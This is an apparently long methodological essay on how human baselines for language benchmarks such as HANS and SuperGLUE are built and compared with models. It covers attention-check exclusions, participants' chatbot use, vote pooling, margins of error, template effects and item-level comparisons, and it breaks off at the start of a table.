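Even attentive people sometimes press the wrong button. If they get 2% of controls wrong, the chance that one of them gets all ten right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the HANS rule excludes 18% of them. The table compares this rule with one that allows one mistake.

| Error rate on controls | Excluded after one mistake | Excluded after two mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (attentive) | 18% | 2% |
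| 5% (attentive but tired) | 40% | 9% |
| 15% (guesses on 30% of items) | 80% | 46% |
| 50% (guesses on everything) | 99.9% | 99% |

If attentive people slip 2% of the time, 200 of them would have produced only about 37 exclusions, so slips alone can't account for the 105. If careless people also never pass, then about 116 of the 200 were attentive, and the rule excluded 21 of them. Forgiving one mistake would have kept nearly all of those 21, but it would also have kept more of the people who were reading only part of the time.

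Survey researchers have run into the same problem. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment with four attention checks, one of which told people to select red and green as their favourite colours whatever they preferred. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each check. If the checks had measured attention perfectly, the same people would have passed all four, but the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. Nakamura and Imai warn that keeping only those who pass can badly bias a result in either direction.

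To address this, Nakamura and Imai estimate how many people were attentive from how passes and failures on different checks correlate. The method requires at least three checks and assumes that, among equally attentive people, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing another. In a second experiment, on spotting false news, 66% of people answered all three comprehension questions correctly, but the estimated share who had taken in the advice they read was higher.

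Failure rates also depend heavily on the check. In *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020), a study of how people judge virtual characters, 3 of 72 participants failed a check on sound and picture, while 32 failed at least one of two checks that used the same video. Laboratory participants did no better on the same-video checks than online participants. Since 96% of participants passed the sound and picture check, the 44% failure rate on the other two probably reflects the checks more than the people.

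### Keeping the careless and keeping only the best

A researcher who excludes nobody will underestimate what people can do. If the 105 excluded HANS participants had been guessing, including them would have lowered the crowd's accuracy from 76% to about 62%, only 7 points above BERT's average. There is good evidence that people who fail attention checks give worse data. Li (2022) compared answers to a survey taken after the 2018 US election with official voting records. For every type of attention check, people who failed had answered less accurately.

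The opposite mistake is to keep only people who score well. If 100 people, each with a true accuracy of 76%, label 57 items, luck alone will give their scores a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the top half will average about 80.5%. A researcher who kept that half would raise the human score by 4.5 points without finding anyone better at the task. Selecting people on separate practice items, as the SuperGLUE team did, avoids this effect of luck. But if the practice items are difficult, it still selects for ability, so the resulting score is that of good performers.

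The HANS controls are reasonable in this respect because they were separate from the scored items, and nearly anyone who reads English can tell that a sentence entails itself. But even an easy check changes who is in the sample. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* (Siritzky, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who had failed attention checks with 919 who had met all the study's requirements. The 33 reported more ADHD symptoms, more anxiety and less self-control. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention in surveys varies with age, gender, education and the device people use.

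Some researchers therefore leave attention checks out. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which tested reasoning about what other people think, collected 29,259 answers from people in the UK without any checks. It argued that checks provoke some people into deliberately ignoring instructions and screen out too many young and less educated people. Each person received $5 for judging one true-or-false statement. The good pay and short task probably reduced carelessness, but it is impossible to say by how much. If one person in ten had guessed, a true accuracy of 95% would have been measured as 90.5%.

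Siritzky and colleagues suggest analysing the data both with and without the excluded people. For HANS, that would mean publishing a second number beside the 76%. Readers could then see how much of the human score came from the exclusion rule, which was 14 points in the guessing example above.

### Ordinary speakers, trained non-experts or linguists?

The right group depends on what the comparison is for. To find out whether a model reasons as people do, researchers need ordinary speakers, including those who find the items hard. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some said that Jerry had played the violin, although the violin was in the attic and the sentence doesn't say what he played. The subsequence items in HANS include sentences of this type. If ordinary readers misread them, those errors are part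 of how people process language, and a baseline of linguists would hide them.

If the question is whether people can do the task once they understand it, the best group is non-experts who have had instructions, examples and feedback. They are usually the closest match for a model that has learned the labels from training examples. Untrained people may lose points because they don't know how strictly to judge entailment. For example, "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" does not entail that the athletes saw the author, but someone who thinks the task is about what is likely might say it does.

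McCoy and colleagues did not test well-paid non-experts who had practiced on 20 items, so we can't tell what produced the 21-point gap between crowd workers and linguists. The linguists knew more about sentence structure, but they may also have tried harder. If these non-experts scored 95%, the crowd's low score would mostly reflect effort and instructions. If they scored 80%, the linguists' training would be the more likely explanation.

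Linguists are the right choice for checking gold labels and for estimating the best score people can reach. Their 97% on HANS shows that a careful reader can work out nearly all the labels from the sentences alone, which is what McCoy and colleagues needed to know. The score is weaker evidence about English speakers in general, because linguists study constructions like these. But linguists do not always score higher than students, as the OCNLI results showed.

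The choice of human group did not affect the main conclusion about HANS in 2019, because BERT got between 4% and 16% of the non-entailed items right, far below the crowd's 77%. The choice matters when a model's score falls between the groups' scores, which may well happen with stronger models.

### Native speakers and narrow samples

Researchers often restrict a baseline to native speakers. The three HANS linguists were native speakers of English, but McCoy and colleagues do not say whether the crowd workers were. The restriction guarantees less than one might expect, though it seems natural for a test of English.

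In *Individual differences in language attainment*, Dabrowska and Street (2006) challenged the assumption that all normal speakers master the basic constructions of their language. They tested how well native and non-native speakers understood passive sentences, which educated people encounter more often because they occur mainly in writing. In a later study, *More individual differences in language attainment*, Street and Dabrowska had people match sentences to pictures and found considerable differences among native speakers on passives and quantifiers. According to Street (2017), highly educated speakers get almost everything right across such studies, while less educated speakers vary much more. In several studies, non-native speakers did better than native ones.

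Diagnostic suites test constructions such as passives and quantifiers, so a baseline of university students could score near 100% on items that many native speakers get wrong. Such a baseline is fine for estimating a ceiling, but calling it "human performance" would be misleading. A baseline meant to represent ordinary speakers should include people with different levels of education, with scores reported separately for each level. If first language matters to the question, researchers can also test a non-native group and compare the results.

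People don't always answer truthfully when asked about their first language. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people who make money by filling in surveys meant for residents of other countries. Some of them speak little English, and some buy and sell Mechanical Turk identification numbers. Their answers can look like a bot's.

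### When participants use chatbots

Since 2023 researchers have also had to consider that some of the human answers may come from a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They did not know whether this would hold for tasks less suited to language models.

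This contamination is especially damaging when comparing people with models. If a share q of the human answers comes from the model under test, the measured gap shrinks to (1 − q) times the true gap. Suppose people score 76% on their own and the model scores 96%. If 30% of the human answers come from the model, the human score rises to 82% and the gap falls from 20 points to 14.

Ordinary attention checks raise the share of chatbot users in the human sample, because chatbots pass the checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completed whole surveys and passed nearly every standard check. If 20 of 200 participants used a chatbot, 85 were attentive and 95 were careless, the HANS rule would remove the careless people and about 15 of the attentive ones, but none of the chatbot users. Their share would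 rise from 10% to 22%.

How common AI use is depends on whether people are consulting a chatbot or an agent is answering by itself. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood conflated these two problems, and that an agent on a well-run platform would also need a credible account and history. One of these researchers works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

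The best figures on how common AI agents are in online surveys come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Five tests worked well, including some that checked typing patterns or hid instructions in the page that software would read but people would not see. Every commercial agent that ran on simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with only 2.4% of the people. On seven online platforms, the share of participants who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific, which is statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

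Some of those failures may come from people who looked up or pasted answers. A preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, estimates that agents produced 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on nine other platforms. It concludes that differences in quality among human participants are a much larger problem. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood told Retraction Watch in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders can't verify the results because they have no access to the tool. Still, both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform. Amazon permanently closed it on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, so nobody can repeat the HANS or SuperGLUE crowd studies there.

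People who consult a chatbot and enter the answer themselves are harder to detect. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, keystroke records from three Prolific studies in 2025 indicated that about 9% of 928 participants had taken their written answers from elsewhere, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so including such people will probably make the baseline too high.

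People may be less tempted to use a chatbot on short NLI items than on writing tasks, because clicking "entailment" takes a few seconds and copying two sentences into a chatbot takes longer. The temptation grows, however, when the items are harder or right answers earn a bonus. Clicking also produces no typing to analyse, so a researcher who wants keystroke records has to ask for a few written explanations as well.

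Prevention helps to some extent. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up to the summarisation study, about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to, and disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut that share by about half. Response times are of limited use for detection. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* took unusual timing patterns in its data as a sign of bots, but the researchers later accepted a critic's demonstration that the patterns didn't establish this.

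Researchers need to try any detection test on real people before using it to exclude participants. When Zhang and colleagues watched people take their tests in person, more than 16% failed some of the tests that the team rejected. Without an in-person group, a researcher using those tests would have mistaken ordinary human errors for signs of AI.

Collecting the whole baseline in person may be the safest approach for a diagnostic suite, because few answers are needed. Thirty supervised people labelling 57 items each would provide 1,710 answers, or 15 for each of the 114 HANS categories. That is about a third as many as the 95 crowd workers provided.

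## How much do pooling and chance change the human score?

If five people each label 76% of a test's items correctly, about as well as the crowd workers did on HANS, the published human score could be anywhere from 76% to 91%, depending on how researchers combine the answers. The score also depends on chance, because five other people or 100 other items would have given a different result.

### Average, majority vote or best person

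The average individual score measures how well a typical member of the group does. Adding people makes this average more precise but doesn't raise it.

A majority vote usually does raise it. Suppose each of five people has a 0.76 chance of being right on every item, whatever the others answer. With two labels, the vote is right whenever at least three of the five are, and the probability of that is

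10 × 0.76³ × 0.24² + 5 × 0.76⁴ × 0.24 + 0.76⁵ = 0.253 + 0.400 + 0.254 = 0.907

The same people therefore score 76% as individuals and 91% as a panel.

This 15-point gain assumes all the items are equally hard. In practice, item accuracy, the share of people who give the gold label on an item, can vary widely. The average person scores 76% in every row of this table, but the vote's score changes from row to row.

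| Item accuracy | Average person | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 on every item | 76% | 91% |
| 0.95 on half the items, 0.57 on the other half | 76% | 81% |
| 0.95 on three quarters, 0.19 on one quarter | 76% | 76% |

In the second row, the vote is right on nearly all the easy items, as most individuals were, but on only 63% of the hard ones. In the third row, voting lowers accuracy on the hard items from 19% to 5%, which cancels the gain on the easy ones. With two labels, if fewer than half of people choose the gold label, a vote is more likely to be wrong than one person is. With three labels, the gold label can win with less than half the votes, because the wrong votes may be split between the other two.

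In an informal experiment, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a Danish language technology conference whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, using six items from one of the SuperGLUE tasks. One item paired "Fall asleep" with a sentence about a woman who "fell to pieces". The gold label is that the sense is the same, but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Over the six items, the average person agreed with the gold label 52% of the time, and the majority agreed with it on three, so pooling the answers did not raise the score.

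The human accuracy of 88% on SuperGLUE's diagnostic comes from majority votes among five workers, so the typical worker's accuracy is uncertain. Each worker would have been right about 74% of the time if all the items were equally hard and the workers' mistakes were unrelated, or 88% of the time if all five always missed the same items. A model with an accuracy of 80% might therefore be better or worse than a typical worker.

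Reporting only the best person's score inflates the human baseline, because the highest score is partly luck. Keeping only the top scorers has the same effect. If five people each have a true accuracy of 76% and label 100 items, the highest of their scores will average about 81%.

SuperGLUE pools human answers in different ways. Most of its human scores come from votes, but the 80% on the word-sense task is an average of the scores for four sets of answers, all between 79% and 82%. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every individual answer, which would let anyone recompute the human score by a different method or see how far apart the best and worst annotators were.

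### What should the model do to match?

It is natural to compare an average person with a model that answers each item once. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. To imitate a majority vote, researchers can ask a model the same question five times and take the most common answer. This is closer to asking one person five times than to asking five people, because any gap in the model's knowledge affects all five answers. A vote among five different models would be a better match for a human panel.

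Setting a model's temperature to zero can give it the benefit of a vote. If the model answers with a single label, it always gives its most probable one, which would also win a vote over a very large number of samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, it scores 67% on average at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. Comparing the 75% with an average person's score would favor the model, since people can't turn off the randomness in their answers.

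Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Averaging the scores of several answers to each item also reduces the noise, without changing the expected score. For tests where the model answers immediately, researchers can instead use the probability it assigns to the right label as the score.

Choosing the best of several prompts for a model has the same problem with luck as choosing the best person. So does choosing the best of several training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of items were only 0.09 points better than average on another set.

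### How wide is the margin of error?

For an accuracy of a on n unrelated items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[a × (1 − a) / n]

The margin of error for a score of 88% on 100 items is 6.4 points, so the true value probably lies between about 82% and 94%. For a model that scores 87% on all 1,104 items of the diagnostic, the margin is 2 points.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula gives margins that are too narrow on small tests. In simulations where the true accuracy was known, the 95% intervals for 100-item tests contained it only 92.5% of the time. When the score is perfect, the formula fails completely because it gives a margin of zero, which would mean that people never miss such an item. This happens with COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, where people got all 100 of their items right.

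Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. The Wilson interval for the perfect COPA score runs from 96% to 100%. For a score of 88% on 100 items, it runs from 80% to 93%, which is slightly lower than the usual interval and not symmetrical around the score.

The Matthews correlation needs a different method because it isn't an average over items. Bowyer and colleagues suggest starting from the four counts of right and wrong answers for each label. A short program generates thousands of sets of proportions that are plausible given those counts and calculates the score for each set. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

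Wang and colleagues published the human correlation of 0.77 on SuperGLUE's diagnostic without the four counts, so its margin of error can only be estimated roughly. When the labels are fairly balanced, the correlation changes about twice as much as accuracy does, so its margin is about 0.13 and the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.90. PaLM, ST-MoE, ERNIE 3.0 and Turing NLR all scored within that interval, between 0.68 and 0.73. The leaderboard therefore doesn't establish that people were better than these models at the diagnostic's kinds of inference.

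### People and items are both samples

These intervals account only for chance in which items the people answered. The score would also have changed with a different group of people, and a human baseline needs to allow for both sources of variation.

The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised his own field for the reverse mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Psychologists accounted for having tested only a sample of people, but they treated the words and sentences in their experiments as if they were the whole language. As a result, a finding based on 20 words might not hold for another 20.

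If everyone in a group answers every item, the variance of the average score is roughly

(variance between people) / (number of people) + (variance between items) / (number of items) + (remaining variance) / (number of answers)

For example, suppose the average accuracy is 88%, people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and item accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margins are then as follows.

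| People | Items | Answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.9 points |

Treating the 500 answers in the first row as independent gives a margin of 2.8 points, less than half the correct margin. With five people, the margin can't fall below 4.4 points, however many items they label.

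The items in a diagnostic suite may not be a sample of anything. Miller asks readers to imagine that they come from an unlimited pool of similar items, because researchers usually care about the skill behind the score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes an exception when only the specific questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. The GLUE diagnostic has hand-picked items, so an interval for it describes what might have happened if the same people had written more items in the same way, rather than English in general.

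Researchers who have the individual answers can estimate all of this at once with a mixed-effects logistic model:

log-odds of a right answer = b + g × M + (person's ability) + (item's easiness)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. M is 1 for the language model's answers and 0 for people's, so g measures the gap in log-odds between the language model and a typical person on the same item. If g is 0.7, the language model's odds of being right are about twice the person's. It then has a 67% chance of being right on an item where the person has a 50% chance, and a 94% chance where the person has an 88% chance. The statistical model treats people's abilities as draws from one bell curve and items' easiness as draws from another, and estimates the width of each.

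This approach works even when different people answered different items, as often happens with crowd workers. It can also estimate a separate gap for each linguistic phenomenon. However, one language model still counts as one participant, so running it 100 times shows how consistent it is but gives no information about other models.

### Items made from templates

Template-made items are less informative than their number suggests. If a model can handle "The doctor near the actor danced", it can probably handle the same sentence with a lawyer and a judge, so the second item adds little. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect:

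design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same template. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items, which is how many unrelated items would be equally informative. HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 items each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, and the 30,000 items are about as informative as 300 unrelated ones. Generating more items from the same templates would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ.

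The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems made from templates and found a ρ of about 0.74. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. With the ten-template samples, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For BERT on HANS, the published averages for the 15 templates whose items are not entailed imply a ρ of about 0.2, so those 15,000 items give roughly as much information as 75 independent items.

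The GLUE diagnostic has a milder form of the problem, because the 100 items the six researchers labeled were 50 sentence pairs, each used in both directions. If the correlation ρ within a pair were 0.3, the 100 items would give about as much information as 77 independent items.

To correct for this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for whether items in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the correction needs a fair number of groups. With ten templates, Qiu found that resampling whole templates, a similar method, produced intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. He got better results by estimating ρ from other questions beforehand and widening the ordinary interval to match.

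### Testing people and the model on the same items

When people and a model answer the same items, researchers can compare them item by item, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap in accuracy. In an invented example, a human panel gets 88 of 100 items right and a model gets 78.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 75 | 13 |
| People wrong | 3 | 9 |

If the two scores came from separate sets of 100 items, the 10-point gap would have a margin of 10.3 points, so it could be due to chance. McNemar's test uses only the 16 items that one side got right and the other got wrong. If people and the model were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to favor either side, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2% of the time. Pairing the scores by item also shrinks the margin on the gap to 7.6 points. The result still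 applies only to this panel, because the test doesn't account for how scores would vary with different people.

The gain from pairing comes from the nine items that both sides missed. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only two or three of the same items, and pairing would not help. Models trained in similar ways tend to find the same items hard, so pairing often helps when comparing them. It may help less when comparing people with a model that relies on shortcuts, since the model could fail on items that people find easy.

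Averaging several answers from each model helps further. Wang estimates that on a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between two language models is about 11 points if researchers ignore the pairing and take one answer per problem. It falls to 8 points with pairing and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging. People remember their earlier answers, so researchers can't average out the noise in one person's answers by repeating the questions, though they can ask more people.

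Even paired comparisons need more items than most human baselines have. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the answers have no randomness. By the same formula, 100 items are enough to detect only differences of about 9 points or more. PaLM and the human panel differed by about one point of accuracy on the SuperGLUE diagnostic.

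### How much does a model's score vary?

When fine-tuning was the standard way to prepare a model for NLI, one source of variation was the training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS they differed enormously:

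| Items that are not entailed | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" after the subject | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All lexical overlap items | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The BERT in the original HANS study got every swapped item wrong, but another run of the same training might have got two thirds of them right. The broader conclusion held up, because even the best run scored only 55% on the lexical overlap items, well below the crowd workers' 77% on items that are not entailed.

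A later study, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes the 100 runs as two groups, one that used sentence structure on the lexical overlap items and one that treated sentences more like unordered lists of words. An average over all the runs mixes the two groups. Voting would not have corrected every error either, since all 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI items wrong.

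Most current models answer from a prompt, so prompt wording has become a more important source of variation. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small models on 500 MNLI items with four prompts that differed in phrasing, order, framing and whether they included worked examples. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 0.8 to 53.8 points, with a median of 19. The choice of prompt could therefore change a model's score by more than the 21-point difference between crowd workers and linguists on HANS. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that gave every item the same label would have no gap.

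Some of this variation may come from the scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee used a program that read only the first character of each response. When they prompted five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. The responses often began with words such as "Let" or "First", which the program marked as wrong. When they searched the same responses for the final answer, accuracy rose to 76%.

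Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring explains much of what researchers have called prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks, none of which was designed for NLI. For Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across prompts was 28 points when they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, and 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the written response was right. But a steady average can hide changes on individual items. When people checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions, it was right on all 12 prompts or wrong on all 12 for only 52% of the questions.

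Prompt wording can also change the scores of larger and newer models, at least on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel a model's outputs are, reports that Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. This is weak evidence about NLI, because in NLI a model only has to choose a label, and because rewording a request for something novel may change what is being requested.

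Rewording the items can also change scores. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on science questions after paraphrasing. People might also lose a few points on the paraphrases, so a comparison would need human answers to both versions. The wording of instructions presumably affects people too, but the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE come from one set of instructions per task, so the size of that effect can't be measured from them.

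## What do item-by-item results show that an average hides?

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 NLI items right. They may have missed the same 20 items, in which case the same inferences are probably hard for both. Or the model may have missed 20 items that the person got right. Their average scores are equal either way, so you need the item-by-item results to distinguish the two cases.

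### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of how far two test-takers miss the same items, which they call error consistency. They begin with the observed agreement, the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate test-takers will agree on most items even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If p and q are the two accuracies, then

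expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two test-takers each score 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 70 of the 100 items, their error consistency is 0.02 / 0.32, or only 0.06. They share five misses, compared with the four or so expected from unrelated mistakes.

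| Items both miss | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

With 100 items, luck alone can produce values between about −0.2 and 0.2, so 0.06 is no evidence of shared difficulties.

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people and neural networks on image recognition. In one experiment, both had to name objects in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average error consistency was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other. The figure for pairs of people is the natural benchmark for a model, since random slips keep even two people who reason alike from reaching 1.

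Error consistency is hard to interpret when the two accuracies are far apart. The linguists scored 97% on HANS and BERT scored 55%. Even if BERT had missed every item that a linguist missed, their error consistency could not have exceeded 0.07, because BERT made so many other mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using items on which neither side is perfect or at chance. They also note that two systems can make the same mistakes by different methods, as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list through different steps.

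### People and 240 models on the GLUE diagnostic

Error consistency compares two test-takers at a time. When many people answer each item, researchers can compare the share of people who get it right with the share of models that do. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues did this in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021), using 15 items from each of seven categories of the GLUE diagnostic, with the three labels equally common.

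To get a varied population of models, they treated every trained network as a separate individual. They took ten families of transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, in smaller and larger versions. They varied which NLI datasets the networks trained on, and left some without general language training, without NLI training or without either. This gave 183 transformers, and they added 57 LSTMs, an older type of network.

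The human answers came from Mechanical Turk. Laverghetta and colleagues wanted to exclude people who weren't trying but keep honest people who scored low, because an item that everyone gets right reveals nothing about relative difficulty. Their attention checks were ordinary NLI items on which at least 90% of 100 earlier annotators had agreed, so they were hard to recognise as checks. Workers also had to write a short reason for each answer. The screening then had three steps:

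1. Keep only the first submission from anyone who took part twice.
2. Reject workers who scored below 40% overall and accept those above 60%. Between the two, reject anyone who got less than 75% of the attention checks right.
3. Read the remaining workers' reasons, and reject those who wrote things like "good" or pasted in part of the question.

The study ran in five phases, and only workers accepted in one phase could go on to the next. Up to 200 people took the first phase, which consisted entirely of attention checks. The analysis used answers from 27 people.

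The table gives the rank correlation between human and model accuracy across items. It is 1 if the items have the same order of difficulty for people and models, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Category | People and transformers | People and LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional structure ("and", "or", "if") | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 | 0.47 |
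| World knowledge | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Lexical entailment | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Quantifiers | 0.57 | −0.22 |
| Richer logical structure (such as time and number) | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Morphological negation | −0.28 | 0.27 |

One item on prepositional phrases has the premise that Cape sparrows eat seeds, "along with soft plant parts and insects", and the hypothesis that the plant parts and insects eat seeds. In five of the seven categories, the items that were hard for people also tended to be hard for transformers. An average over the whole diagnostic would not show that this agreement varies by category.

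The correlation of −0.28 for morphological negation doesn't establish that the items people find easy are hard for models, because with only 15 items its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.3. People also averaged above 90% in this category, compared with 55% for the models, which left little human variation to explain. If the items' true human accuracies had a mean of 93% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the sampling error with 27 people answering each item would be about 5 points, so most of the measured differences between items would be noise. Even a model that ranked the items perfectly would then show a correlation of only about 0.5. With a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation for such a model would be about 0.94.

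The high correlations also call for some caution. Laverghetta and colleagues picked the seven categories because models had improved on them substantially with training, so the results may not hold for the other 13 they could have used. The model averages include untrained networks, and single families of models sometimes gave quite different results. RoBERTa, for example, matched people on morphological negation much better than the other models did. Differences in difficulty between labels can also produce a high correlation. If both people and models do worse on neutral items than on contradictions, their item accuracies will rise and fall together, whether or not they handle "or" and "if" in the same way.

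The screening probably also excluded some people who tried hard but scored low. Guessing among three labels gives 33%, so someone who scored 38% was excluded, however hard they tried and whatever reasons they wrote. The 27 people had passed several rounds of selection, so they were probably more careful than the average worker.

Psychologists often check whether the people who get an item right also do well on the rest of the test. On this measure, the models' results matched the human results no better than random guessing did. The models were therefore better at reproducing which items people find hard than which items separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

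Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022) presented the study again in *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, where they concluded more boldly that transformers could supply human-like test data without extensive human trials. The 27 people, the 240 models and the correlations are the same as in 2021, so the second paper is not a replication.

### Item response theory

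Item accuracy depends on who happens to answer. An item that 70% of linguists get right is probably harder than one that 70% of untrained crowd workers get right. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's abilities and items' difficulties together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that a person gets an item right is

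1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if the ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* gives an example from a test of verbal intelligence, an item that people have an even chance of solving if their ability is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

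A fuller version adds two more numbers for each item:

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of getting the item right by guessing, which is about one third with three labels. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates people whose ability is above its difficulty from people whose ability is below it. Ignoring guessing, people one unit above and one unit below the difficulty have 88% and 12% chances of answering correctly if a is 2, but 62% and 38% if a is 0.5. If a is negative, more able people get the item wrong more often, most likely because the gold label is wrong or the wording is misleading. Discrimination is therefore useful for checking a diagnostic suite, since hard items and flawed items can both have low accuracy.

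Estimating an item's difficulty precisely requires answers from many people. Even if researchers knew everyone's ability exactly, the 95% margin of error on an item's difficulty would be at least 0.75 units with 27 people, and about 1.5 units for an item that 93% get right. With 1,000 people, these margins shrink to 0.12 and 0.24. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) treats 99 answers per item as enough for a basic Rasch analysis. Laverghetta and colleagues acknowledge that some item response models need thousands.

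When Laverghetta and colleagues fitted Rasch models to their data, some of the correlations changed a great deal. The correlation for propositional structure fell from 0.93 to 0.61, and the one for lexical entailment rose from 0.62 to 0.88. The likely reason is that they also switched from a rank correlation to a Pearson correlation. If everyone answers every item, the Rasch model orders the items the same way as plain accuracy, so it can't change a rank correlation. But a Pearson correlation also depends on the distances between items, and the Rasch scale stretches those distances among very easy or very hard items.

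Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, had far more human data to work with. They used difficulties that some of them had earlier estimated for 180 SNLI pairs from the answers of about 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, using the version of the model with all three item numbers. Four of the pairs, in paraphrase, were:

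| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Difficulty |
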